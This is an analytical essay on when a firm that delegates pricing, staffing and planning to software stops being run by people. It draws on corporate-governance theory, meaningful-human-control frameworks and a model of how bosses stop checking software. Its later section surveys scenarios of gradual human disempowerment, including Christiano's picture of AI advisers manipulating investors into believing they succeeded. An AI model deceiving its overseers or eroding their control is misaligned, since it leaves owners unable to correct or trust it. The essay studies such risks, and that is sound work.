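# When a firm that uses AI is still run by people

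## Owning a firm, deciding for it, and signing off its decisions

A firm has owners, who hold its shares or assets and keep whatever profit remains after it has paid everyone else. It has people with the legal right to decide on its behalf, usually a board of directors and the senior officers. Someone also has to work out what the firm will do, such as what to charge, whom to employ and what to buy. In a corner shop one person fills all these roles. In a large company different people fill them, and lawyers and economists have debated the consequences for about a century. More recently, software has begun to set prices, draw up staff rotas and order stock, while the people who own and direct the business keep their formal roles and still sign off its decisions.

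*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, and it belongs to whoever must approve the decision under the firm's rules. *Real authority* is effective control over which option the firm takes, whoever signs. A board has formal authority over the budget it votes on, but if the finance director writes the budget, nobody on the board can judge it and the board always approves it, then the finance director has real authority. A *human-owned firm* is one whose shares or assets belong to people, directly or through other bodies such as holding companies. A *human-run firm* is one in which people hold real authority over the decisions that matter most to it. For most of the history of business, human-owned firms were also human-run because only people could run them, though the people running them were often not the owners.

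### Owners without control

The classic account is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They described a typical nineteenth-century business as owned by individuals or small groups, managed by them or their appointees, and limited in size by their personal wealth. The modern corporation removed that limit by pooling the money of tens or even hundreds of thousands of investors under one management. Berle and Means argued that, just as a worker who entered a factory gave up the direction of his labour, an investor who bought shares gave up the direction of his property and might become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

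Means (1931) had defined the terms the year before in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. Ownership is having interests in an enterprise, control is having power over it, and management is acting for it. In his example of a child who owns a business, the child has almost no power over it, while the guardian has a great deal of power but little stake. At the Ford Motor Company, by contrast, Henry Ford and his family held all the shares, and Ford himself owned, controlled and ultimately managed the firm. Means also noted that someone who does nothing at all can still be an owner but is hard to call a manager.

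In the biggest companies, owners lost control without losing any legal rights. At the end of 1929 the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. A shareholder with so small a stake could stay away from the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that counted for next to nothing, or sign a proxy form that passed the vote to a committee. The management picked the committee, and the committee's votes elected the directors, so the management in effect chose its own successors. Means wrote that the shareholder could "play only the part of the rubber stamp". He classified the 200 largest American corporations and found that people who owned little of the stock controlled most of them.

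For practical purposes, Means treated control as belonging to whoever could actually pick the board, and he admitted that it was often hard to tell who that was. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of the voting stock of Standard Oil of Indiana and had been in substantial control of it for years when he fell out with its chairman, Colonel Stewart, and asked him to resign. Stewart refused and kept the proxy machinery from him, so Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders himself, hire eminent lawyers and draw heavily on his prestige. Days before the election of 1929 both sides were claiming a majority. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of the votes outstanding, but until the quarrel nobody had needed to know how far his control depended on Stewart's cooperation. Means thought that in many other companies even the insiders could not have said who was in charge.

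Scholars have since disputed how widespread the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, surveyed the historical literature and granted that patterns of ownership and control in American public companies had varied a lot, but still found the separation an appropriate reference point for the United States. The dispute is about how common the separation was, not whether it can occur.

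Losing control mattered because the people who gained it had interests of their own. In an example from the book's chapter on *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a controlling group with 60 per cent of the shares sells the company a property and makes a million dollars at the company's expense. The group loses $600,000 through its own shares but still comes out $400,000 ahead, while the other shareholders lose $400,000. The smaller the group's stake, the more it gains from such a sale. According to Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Berle and Means saw this self-dealing as the central problem and the law as the main remedy. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who recast the theory in 1976, looked more at managers' perquisites and at private remedies such as financial incentives.

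Software cannot enrich itself, so the self-dealing argument does not apply to it directly, though it may apply to the company that supplies it. The owner's situation does carry over. Berle and Means's shareholder had a right to make decisions but could not usefully exercise it, and the decisions were made elsewhere.

### The four steps of a decision

If managers could help themselves so easily, it is odd that companies with powerless owners did so well. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, set out to explain why such organisations survive, and their answer depends on cutting a decision into four steps:

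- **Initiation:** someone generates a proposal for using the firm's resources or for making a contract.
- **Ratification:** someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- **Implementation:** someone carries out the chosen ones.
- **Monitoring:** someone measures how well the people involved performed, and rewards them accordingly.

A hotel manager who asks for money to refurbish the top floor initiates a decision. Head office ratifies it by choosing that request over others. The manager then hires the builders, and a year later head office looks at what the new rooms earned and sets the manager's bonus.

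Typically the same people initiate and implement a decision, so Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". People who manage decisions but bear little of the financial result have some reason to serve their own interests, and owners have little protection if those people also approve and monitor their own decisions. The theory therefore holds that organisations whose managers do not bear the risk will tend to survive by having different people manage and control any given decision. Large firms do this at every level, because the detailed knowledge needed for decisions is spread among many people and hard to pass on. Junior staff propose decisions, and senior staff approve and check them. At the top, a board keeps the power to hire, fire and set the pay of the leading managers, and to ratify and monitor the big decisions.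 Where the same few people both manage and control decisions, as in a small partnership or family firm, the theory predicts that ownership will stay mostly with them, or with relatives and associates who are well placed to watch them.

Fama and Jensen support this by describing how the pattern fits many kinds of organisation, from listed companies and accounting partnerships to mutual funds, universities and the Catholic Church. They do not test it statistically, and almost any arrangement can be explained after the fact by arguing that it survived because it works. The four steps are useful even to someone who doubts the theory.

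The steps don't each require a person. Software can generate the proposals, carry out the approved ones and compile the figures on how they turned out, while a person keeps the right of ratification. Approval is then still separate from proposal, but much of what made it useful is gone. Fama and Jensen's board hears from several top managers about their own initiatives and one another's, hears from lower managers about their superiors, and has a range of initiatives to choose among. A person who keeps only ratification may get a single proposal backed by the software's forecasts, and will judge the result next year from the software's report.

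Someone who approves every decision may still be using judgement. *Ratification* is any approval of a decision that someone or something else has prepared. It becomes *rubber-stamping* when the approver uses no judgement and would approve almost anything. The two can look identical from outside. Fama and Jensen met the same difficulty with chief executives who seem to dominate their boards. They thought this sometimes meant that decision control had failed, but expected that more often the executive was good at working with the control system. A long run of approvals is consistent with either explanation, so telling them apart takes criteria of control that go beyond a record of votes.

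### A chain of forty hotels

Consider an invented case. A family owns a chain of 40 hotels. It holds all the shares, several of its members sit on the board, and each hotel has a manager who sets the room prices, draws up the rota and orders the linen. Over some years the chain hands work to a software system in stages. For the decisions that each stage brings in, the four steps fall like this:

| Stage | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
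|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software suggests room prices | Software | Hotel manager, by accepting or changing the price | Hotel manager | Head office |
| Its prices stand unless a manager objects | Software | Hotel manager, by not objecting | Software | Head office |
| It also sets staffing and purchasing | Software | Hotel manager, by not objecting | Software | Head office, from the software's figures |
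| It drafts the yearly plan | Software | Board, by signing | Software, through prices, rotas and orders | Software, in its report to the board |

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels whose managers received recommended prices from an outside revenue-management company. Managers could accept a recommendation with a single click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in. They changed the price of a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the recommendations changed about four times as often. When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84 per cent of the time on average, and 95 per cent of the time when the recommended change exceeded a tenth of the current price. Garcia and colleagues say that the machines hold "real authority", because processing the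 information is so much harder for a person than for the software. That may go a little far for these nine hotels, because the 84 per cent excludes the occasions when managers left the old price in place, which was the more common response.

A manager who ignores the software's suggested prices keeps the old ones, but once the software's prices take effect unless somebody objects, a manager who ignores them accepts the new ones. Real authority over prices can therefore move to the software without anyone becoming less attentive or giving up a right.

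Hotels have a business reason to make that switch. Garcia and colleagues fitted a model to their data and estimate that, compared with never changing prices, the managers' pricing reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 per cent. Letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel. The results are also a hint of the supplier's separate interest, because they imply that the supplier overstated the needed price changes by about a fifth to prod slow managers into acting.

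According to the study, some pricing companies already let software make changes within a set range and ask for a person's approval only outside it. Lighthouse, a vendor of hotel software, announced a "Revenue Agent" for early 2026, and its product chief said the aim was to move "from decision support to decision execution" within a strategy that the user defines. This is a sales announcement, and it doesn't show how closely hotels watch such a product. *AI-First Hotels* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, lists staffing and purchasing among the operations for which hotel companies that are scaling up AI now use it. The yearly plan is the stage that remains speculative.

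The family owns every share throughout, the directors keep their seats, and the chain keeps its name. By Means's test the family controls the chain as fully as Henry Ford controlled his company, since nobody else can choose the board. The owners Berle and Means described lost control because there were too many of them, each with too few shares. Here one family holds all the shares, yet software still takes over the decisions. Fama and Jensen's reasoning about family firms also stops applying, because it relied on the people who bear the risk making the decisions, and by the last stage the family bears the risk while software makes most of the decisions. The chain has undergone a *within-firm shift*, a move of real authority from people to software inside a firm that stays in business.

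The family can reasonably reply that it could cancel the software contract tomorrow. Owners who hire a manager they can dismiss are ordinarily seen as still running their business through her, and it is not obvious why software should be different. The strength of this reply depends on whether any of the forty managers could still price a room unaided, and on whether the board would notice a bad plan before it did its damage. Rockefeller also had the power to remove Stewart, but he learned how effective that power was only when he tried to use it.

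An opinion piece in the trade press distinguishes owning a price from setting it, for one price at one hotel (Hospitality Net, *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it*). The family's chain raises the same distinction for a whole business. People ran the chain at the start and own it at every stage. At which stage did they stop running it, and would any public record, such as the company register, the filed accounts or a national business survey, show that they had?

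## Criteria for saying that people control a firm

We need a criterion to say at which stage people stopped running the hotel chain. A firm should meet it when people have real authority over a decision and fail it when they don't. Five candidates are worth testing, and each gets at least one case wrong.

### Five candidates

The simplest criterion is *the power to overrule*. People control a decision if they can reject or change it and their rejection takes effect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require the overseer of an AI system to have this kind of causal power, and they exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. But even a working power to overrule can give people little control. Suppose software sends a hotel manager 600 price changes a day, and she can cancel any of them with a click. If she sees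 the new prices but not the forecasts behind them, she can't tell which changes are mistakes, so the software still sets the prices.

She lacks *the ability to judge*, meaning the time, information and skill to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Sterz and colleagues call the knowledge part of this "epistemic access". They add self-control, because an overseer whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander will miss the danger however much she knows. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, operators in automated warfare have little time and incomplete information, and people tend to accept a machine's output passively. But someone who is able to judge may still not do it. The chain's best manager, with twenty years in the trade, could find fault with any price, but she approves them all unread because she would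 rather be with the guests. This criterion would count her as controlling the prices even though she only rubber-stamps them.

*Influence on outcomes* depends on whether the decision would have been different if the managers had judged differently. A manager who thinks a price is too high, but lets it stand because head office wants a written reason for every change, has the power to overrule it but no influence on it. A manager who approves prices without reading them has no influence either, because her views never affect them. Of the five criteria, this one comes closest to the meaning of real authority, but it can give the wrong result when the choice is too narrow. Suppose the software drafts three yearly plans, all of which close the same four hotels, and the directors argue for a day before picking one. They had influence, because they would have picked another plan if they had judged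 differently, but they never got to decide about the closures. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes a similar point about weapons: a person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally.

Those directors needed *control over aims and options*, which people have when they set what the software is to pursue and decide which options come up for choice. They could then have ordered a plan that kept all forty hotels open. But people can meet this criterion and still get results they would reject when the software applies their aims. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes an imagined head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. Over a week it turns down several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already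 taken or a peripheral topic. But most of the refusals fall on her own students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She set the aims, but she would reject this pattern if she saw it, and she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

When the family says it could cancel the contract tomorrow, it is relying on *the ability to withdraw*. A firm meets this criterion if it could switch the software off and still run, at a cost it could bear. Unlike the other four, this criterion is often too strict. A large airline could hardly fly without its reservation system, and a bank could not go back to paper ledgers, yet people decide where the airline flies and to whom the bank lends, so a firm can depend on a tool without handing it the firm's decisions. The criterion can also be too lax, since a chain would satisfy it by keeping a full staff of skilled price-setters who did nothing but watch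 the software.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took a different approach and asked what *meaningful human control* requires, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Many governments and campaigners accepted that people should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that control involved. Having a person present was clearly not enough, since an operator might only press a button whenever a light came on.

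The criteria build on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to help someone in the street but still can't leave the house is not responding to reasons in the required way. Someone who acts after brainwashing may be responding to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

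*Tracking* extends responsiveness to machines. A system tracks people's reasons if it would behave differently when those reasons were different, and if it would also detect the relevant changes in the world. A good record is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but did so by tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

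*Tracing* extends the idea of ownership. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat both tracking and tracing as necessary for meaningful human control.

Applying this to a firm requires first deciding what counts as the system. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski 2025) explains that the framework covers both a machine and the social arrangements around it. For a self-driving car, these arrangements include the traffic and the law. For the hotel chain, they would include the managers, the approval rules and the board. So the family should ask whether the whole chain responds to the family's reasons. A pricing program that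 doesn't respond to them may do no harm if a manager reliably corrects it. The system's boundaries are less clear than in the original cases, which, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out, concerned clearly identifiable things such as a drone or a tank. For instance, it isn't obvious whether the software's supplier is part of the system.

The criteria must also specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they allow for those of designers, programmers or legislators. That is too broad for a firm. A pricing tool that served its supplier's purposes throughout would be under human control, but nobody in the hotel would control it. For a firm to be run by its own people, the system has to track the reasons of the firm's owners, directors and managers, within the law.

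Another criterion is whether the software's decisions would change if the family's reasons did. Suppose the family has promised never to lay off its long-serving housekeepers, and for five years the software's rotas have kept every one of them. The rotas may have kept them only because they cost less than agency staff, in which case the software is responding to costs and not to the promise. The family can find out by checking how the rotas would change if it withdrew the promise, and how they would change if agency rates fell. Baum and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, add that a system can respond well to near reasons and poorly to distant ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, hotel software may fill every room tonight but, over several years, lose the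 regular guests the family most wanted to keep.

The last criterion, tracing, requires at least one person who both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take care of them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. In the hotel, the supplier's engineers know that the forecasts go wrong when a rival opens next door, but they expect the staff to notice. The manager knows that the family will blame her for empty rooms, but she believes that the forecasts allow for rivals. Neither she nor the engineers meet both conditions. Appointing a "responsible officer" would not fix this by itself. Discussing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, Kozlovski argues that designating the safety driver as responsible does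 not achieve tracing unless the driver has the training and the technical means to act on that responsibility.

Tracking covers much of what influence on outcomes and control over aims were meant to capture, and tracing covers much of the ability to judge. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each decision, or to be able to run the firm without the software. Kozlovski also finds a gap in the account when the reasons don't favour any one option. If the family cares about both its staff and its profits, and two plans serve them in different but equally defensible ways, software that picks either plan has responded properly to the family's reasons. Yet many owners would say they wanted to make that choice themselves.

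### Three firms

Three cases test the criteria. The first is the hotel chain at its last stage. The second is an owner who has never contradicted her trusted human chief executive and can barely read the chief executive's accounts. The third is an investment fund whose partners forbid themselves to override their own trading model. In the magazine profile excerpted in Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*, the mathematician Jim Simons says the key to his success was that he "never overrode the model". Renaissance Technologies, the firm he founded, would fit this third case if its partners had turned that habit into a rule.

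| Criterion | Hotel chain, last stage | Owner with trusted chief executive | Fund with a no-override rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to overrule | The board can refuse to sign | The owner can refuse or dismiss | Given up for trades, though the partners could repeal the rule |
| Ability to judge | Weak: the figures come from the software | Owner weak, chief executive strong | Weak for a single trade, strong for the model |
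| Influence on outcomes | Close to none | Owner little, chief executive great | None on a single trade, great through redesign |
| Aims and options | The family may state an aim; the software drafts the plan | The owner states an aim; the chief executive frames the options | The partners set the aim and build the model |
| Ability to withdraw | Doubtful once managers are out of practice | The owner can hire a successor | The partners could stop trading, but hardly trade the same way by hand |

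The owner meets the criteria about as poorly as the hotel family does, but a person, the chief executive, still runs her company. A firm is human-run only if people have real authority over it, but they need not be the owners. When Berle and Means's shareholders lost control, other people gained it. One therefore has to apply the criteria to everyone in the firm before concluding that people have lost control. At the last stage of the hotel chain, nobody runs the firm as the chief executive runs the owner's company.

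### When choosing the design is enough

If control strictly requires the power to overrule decisions, the fund's partners do not control their trades, which seems wrong. The strongest rival to a case-by-case view of control starts from this problem. On the rival view, people control a firm if they choose its aims and how its software works, even if they play no part in individual decisions.

There is a good deal of support for saying that partners who leave a trading model alone still control the firm. They refrain from interfering because they have thought about when their own judgement is worse than the model's. According to an account in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016), a rout among funds that trade by computer in August 2007 cost Renaissance's Medallion fund almost $1 billion, around a fifth of its value, within days. Its executives were about to sell when the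 market rebounded, and the fund ended the year up 85.9 per cent. They concluded that they should leave the models alone. This is a single episode, and people tell it because it ended well. Fischer and Ravizza's theory also supports the view, since under it somebody who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result.

Some people who write about weapons also hold this view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control with nobody present at the moment of attack, as long as commanders followed NATO's targeting procedures when they decided to use it. They agree that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander would have to understand the weapon's accuracy, the chance of enemy tampering, the likely presence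 of civilians and much else.

Baum and colleagues have worked out the most detailed version, for AI agents that act over long periods. The person in charge writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then reads the record of what it did and revises these terms. They argue that this can fit the European Union's AI Act, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override or stop them. She does not review every action because, they argue, that would defeat the purpose of delegating. The same is true for a hotel that sets hundreds of prices a day.

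So people can control a firm without approving each decision. But "choosing the design" at Renaissance takes a great deal of work. In an interview that Foulke (2015) posted, Simons described about 100 people with doctorates at the firm and said "we keep improving it". Eight years after he retired, he was still suggesting a way to simplify the data behind one of the algorithms, though he said that it didn't work. The hotel family bought its software, signed off an objective and went back to its other affairs. Calling both of these control by design hides the difference that matters, which is that people at Renaissance keep working on the design. If its researchers left and software took over the redesign of the model, the partners would have little left except their aim of making money.

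It is also easy to tell whether a trading fund is meeting its aim, since its gains and losses are counted in dollars every day. A family's aims for its hotels include some that nobody has written down and that the family thinks of only when something violates them, like the refusals to the students. A human manager learns these aims through training and conversation, and an owner who doubts that the manager has understood can ask her. Baum and colleagues argue that these methods are not reliably available with an AI agent. A current language model can give a fluent answer to "do you see why this matters?", but nothing guarantees that the conversation will change how it acts afterwards. They therefore insist on written terms and repeated inspection.

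The fund always kept the power to override. In 2007 the executives almost used it, so their restraint was a decision that they could have made differently on any day. The fund's success therefore can't show that choosing the design would be enough for people without that power. Baum and colleagues don't claim that it would. In their scheme, terms set in advance determine when a person should step in, and they warn that documents and inspection schedules can decay into "oversight theatre". If software can't be made to follow such terms, they think high-risk uses should wait. Their theory is about a single person in charge, and they say that it would need further work before it could apply to an institution, which would include a company board.

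Much of the rival view still holds. When a task is narrow and feedback is quick and accurate, people who understand the design and keep working on it may control the outcome better than people who approve each step. The view fails when the design work is reduced to approving an objective, because almost anything the software did would then be compatible with what people chose.

### Boards that always said yes

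A sceptic may argue that AI changes nothing, because boards have long approved whatever human managers proposed, and a board that approves the software's plan is doing the same.

The sceptic is largely right about the board itself. A director who couldn't judge the finance director's budget can't judge the software's either, and she has almost no real authority in either case. Fama and Jensen doubted that many boards were ever that passive. But even if most are, it still matters who or what prepared the plan, and a human manager might differ from software in four ways.

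One criterion is accountability. A chief executive knows that her board can question her, dismiss her and take her to court. Kozlovski discusses a human-resources executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system that turns out to be biased against Black women. Herbert had the final say, but it is hard to settle how far he is responsible. Baum and colleagues would reply that responsibility need not vanish, because whoever delegates to software still owes an explanation when things go wrong, even if she was not at fault. That keeps a person answerable without giving her more control, and she may not feel answerable. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had a choice. Relying on AI does weaken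 accountability, but a firm can restore much of it by giving named people the means to act as well as the blame.

Replaceability depends on who can take over as well as on how easy removal is. A software subscription is easier to end than the tenure of a chief executive, who may have a long contract and friends on the board. But when a chief executive leaves, authority passes to another person, and her deputy and the other managers know the business. When a firm drops its software, the only available successor may be more software, if the managers who used to do the work have left or forgotten how.

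The argument from speed is that software makes thousands of decisions between two board meetings. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. But the staff of forty hotels also make thousands of decisions between board meetings, and no board ever reviewed those. The difference is that one program now makes them all, so a flaw in it affects every hotel on the same night, whereas forty managers make different mistakes, many of which cancel out.

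The remaining difference is that a human manager needs other people in order to act. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without human labour and thought. Their argument is about whole societies and is not based on measurements, but the mechanism is familiar in firms. A chief executive with a reckless plan needs a finance director to move the money, a lawyer to draw up the contracts and hotel managers to carry out the plan. Any of them may object, delay, resign or go to the board. Software that writes the plan, places the orders and compiles the report can act without them.

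Employees do go along with bad plans, and some obstruct good ones to protect themselves, so this check was never dependable. It is still the most important of the four, because it works even when the board is useless. If the sceptic is right that boards mostly rubber-stamped decisions, then the judgement of people lower down kept their firms under human control, and the hotel chain hands those people's work to software.

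### Where the line falls

People might lose control of a firm at a definite point or gradually. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* notes that it is unclear whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their account to be all-or-nothing. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* makes explicit that tracking comes in degrees, since a system can respond to its controllers' reasons more or less well. Tracing looks more clear-cut because it requires somebody who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, but Kozlovski observes that the framework is deliberately vague about "understand", which could mean knowing how the software usually behaves or knowing its inner workings. Influence also comes in degrees, because managers may catch most bad proposals, a few, or none.

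Control also differs from one function of a firm to another. The chain can let software set its prices while people negotiate the loans, choose the sites and appoint the managers, so describing control function by function is more informative than giving the firm a single grade. Calling a firm "human-run" still requires an overall judgment, which depends on who makes the decisions that matter most to that firm. For the fund, those are decisions about trading. For the hotels, whether to close four of them matters far more than the price of one room on a Tuesday. The functions also affect one another. Once software sets prices, staffing and purchasing, it has determined most of the figures in the yearly plan before the board sees a draft.

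At its first stage, when software only suggests prices, the hotel chain is human-run on any of the five criteria. When prices take effect unless a manager objects, real authority over prices may well pass to the software, but people still decide everything else and could take pricing back. Once software also runs staffing and purchasing, the answer is arguable, because the board still writes the plan but relies on the software's figures, and the managers are losing practice. The most defensible place to draw the line is the last stage, when software drafts the plan, provided that the directors sign it largely unchanged. If instead they set detailed aims, checked the figures against an outside source, sent drafts back and kept enough managers who could take over, people would still be running the chain. Two chains could therefore buy the same software and divide the four steps of a decision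 identically, yet only one would be human-run, depending on what the directors did between receiving the plan and signing it.

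## Why competition might push managers to stop checking the machine

To check its pricing software, a hotel chain has to pay for outside figures and for managers who can still price a room themselves. A rival that uses the same software without checking it has lower costs. Several writers on AI conclude that firms will stop checking even when their owners and managers would rather continue.

### The argument and its history

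The argument has four steps:

1. Software becomes able to make a firm's decisions about as well as its people can, at a fraction of the cost and time.
2. Human review adds back some of the cost and much of the delay.
3. Customers favour the firm that charges less or answers sooner, and investors favour the firm that grows.
4. Firms that keep human review therefore lose customers and capital, until they shrink, close or drop the review.

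Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict oversight to fall behind those "willing to cede substantial control to AI systems", perhaps until they can't compete. They argue that investors add to the pressure, because a firm can copy software to a new site for the price of the computing, while a person takes years to train. They add that employers have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for software.

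Kulveit and colleagues also argue that once people expect machines to take over a task, firms have less reason to teach it and employees less reason to learn it. A hotel chain that expects to buy pricing software in three years won't spend those years teaching trainee managers to price rooms. When the software arrives, few people can check it, even though no rival has yet forced the chain to do anything.

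In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper mainly about national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain why firms might be unable to return to human control. Once some firms run at the speed of software, the others need more software to keep up. They first hand over emails and office administration, then the running of departments and supply chains too large for a person to follow, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. This can happen without anyone intending it, through small decisions that each save some time or money, much as the hotel chain handed over its prices, then its rotas, then its plan.

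The idea predates these papers by several years. Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which technology companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let it manage their staff directly, and companies that don't follow fall behind. Eventually even worried board members can't tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. Each version ends in human extinction, a much larger claim than a question about firms requires. He concludes that competitive pressure works like a control loop, in which others carry the process on if one firm or profession holds out. On that view, persuading a single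 firm to keep its reviewers would change very little.

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) relies more on measurement than on rivalry between firms. Christiano argues that software can learn by trial and error to achieve anything people can score over a short period, such as profit, and that human reasoning about goals that are hard to score can't keep up. He imagines investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Unlike these investors, the shareholders Berle and Means described could discover that they had no influence.

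More recently, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) restated the argument in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A firm may want to keep some discretion for its people, but rivals that keep none can force it to give that up. Their argument concerns AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, so that human decision-makers would slow down the whole economy. The claim about competition comes from their review of earlier work, not from their formal model, which is about how much a society should pay to avoid a catastrophe.

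None of these papers measures the pressure on firms. They are about software better than what most firms now have, and some of the first shops that AI systems ran in trials lost money. But part of the argument doesn't depend on future software. A manager who has every right to say no might still stop checking, and economists worked out why long before there was AI to supervise.

### Why a sensible boss stops looking

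Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of a boss and a subordinate who have to choose one project from several that look alike. Some of the projects would do serious harm, so nobody wants to choose blindly. The subordinate finds out what every project is worth with probability *e*, and otherwise learns nothing. The boss finds out with probability *E*, and the surer she wants to be, the more effort it costs her. Then one of three things happens:

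- The boss has found out, so she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- Only the subordinate has found out. He proposes his favourite and the boss approves it, because it suits her with probability *a* and a guess of her own could be terrible.
- Neither has found out, and they do nothing.

The boss always has formal authority. The subordinate has real authority whenever he knows the options and she doesn't, which happens in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of decisions.

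To see how hard she will try, suppose that her favourite project is worth 1 to her, that an unsuitable one is worth nothing and that her effort costs *E*²/2. (Aghion and Tirole leave the cost function more general.) Her expected payoff is

*E* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*a* − *E*²/2

The first term is what she gets when she knows the options, and the second is what she gets by approving the subordinate's proposal. If she makes herself slightly more likely to know, she gains 1 in place of the *ea* she could have expected anyway, and the extra effort costs her *E*. She stops where the two are equal:

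*E* = 1 − *ae*

Suppose pricing software takes the subordinate's place and 90 per cent of the options it ranks first suit the boss, so *a* = 0.9. The table compares software that has information about the options half the time with software that nearly always has it.

| | Weaker software (*e* = 0.5) | Stronger software (*e* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the boss makes herself | 55% | 14.5% |
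| Decisions the software makes and she approves | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| No decision | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Software's choices that don't suit her, as a share of all decisions | about 2% | about 8% |
| Her payoff after the cost of effort | 0.60 | 0.87 |

When the software gets stronger, its share of decisions rises from under a quarter to over four fifths without any change in the rules. The boss is much better off because she now gets a decision in nearly every case with less effort, even though decisions that go against her wishes are almost four times as common. So she isn't relying on the software out of laziness or gullibility.

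The model doesn't include competition yet, and a monopolist would cut back her effort in the same way. But we can use it to work out how much a boss loses by refusing to cut back. Suppose a conscientious boss with the stronger software keeps studying the options as hard as before, so *E* stays at 0.55. Her payoff is then 0.78 instead of 0.87, about a tenth less than that of a rival who lets most proposals through. In an industry with thin margins, this is the kind of gap Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

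The boss also has to know *a*, the share of the time that the software's choice suits her. If the true figure is 60 per cent but she believes the supplier's figure of 90 per cent, she checks the software's decisions no more than before, and about a third of all decisions go against her. She would check more if she knew this, but she isn't checking enough to discover it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human subordinate works less when he expects the boss to overrule him, so she has a second reason to check less, which is to keep him motivated. Much of their paper is about this trade-off. Checking software doesn't make it work less, so *e* stays constant in the figures above, and everything in the table comes from the boss saving her own effort.

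A human reviewer may stop making an effort as the AI improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models a firm that must decide whether an employee or an AI gets the final say. The AI's choices fit the firm's interests better, but the employee will study the options only if her judgement is likely to count, and a better AI makes that less likely. When the firm needs her effort, it may do best to give her the final say, spend less on making the AI reliable, or even use a somewhat biased AI. This is an exception to the competition argument, because a profit-seeking firm might deliberately hold its software back. It applies only while the employee knows something useful that the AI doesn't, and some firms will give up useful knowledge too. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Ajay Agrawal,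 Gans and Avi Goldfarb) shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give a subordinate more real authority, and most of them are common in firms that use software. One is overload. If the boss takes on a second hotel and finds it twice as hard to study the options, she does so half as often, and the stronger software's share of decisions rises from 81 to 88 per cent. Another is urgency. Company directors who wait for the annual report before investigating anything usually have to approve it, because they have no time left.

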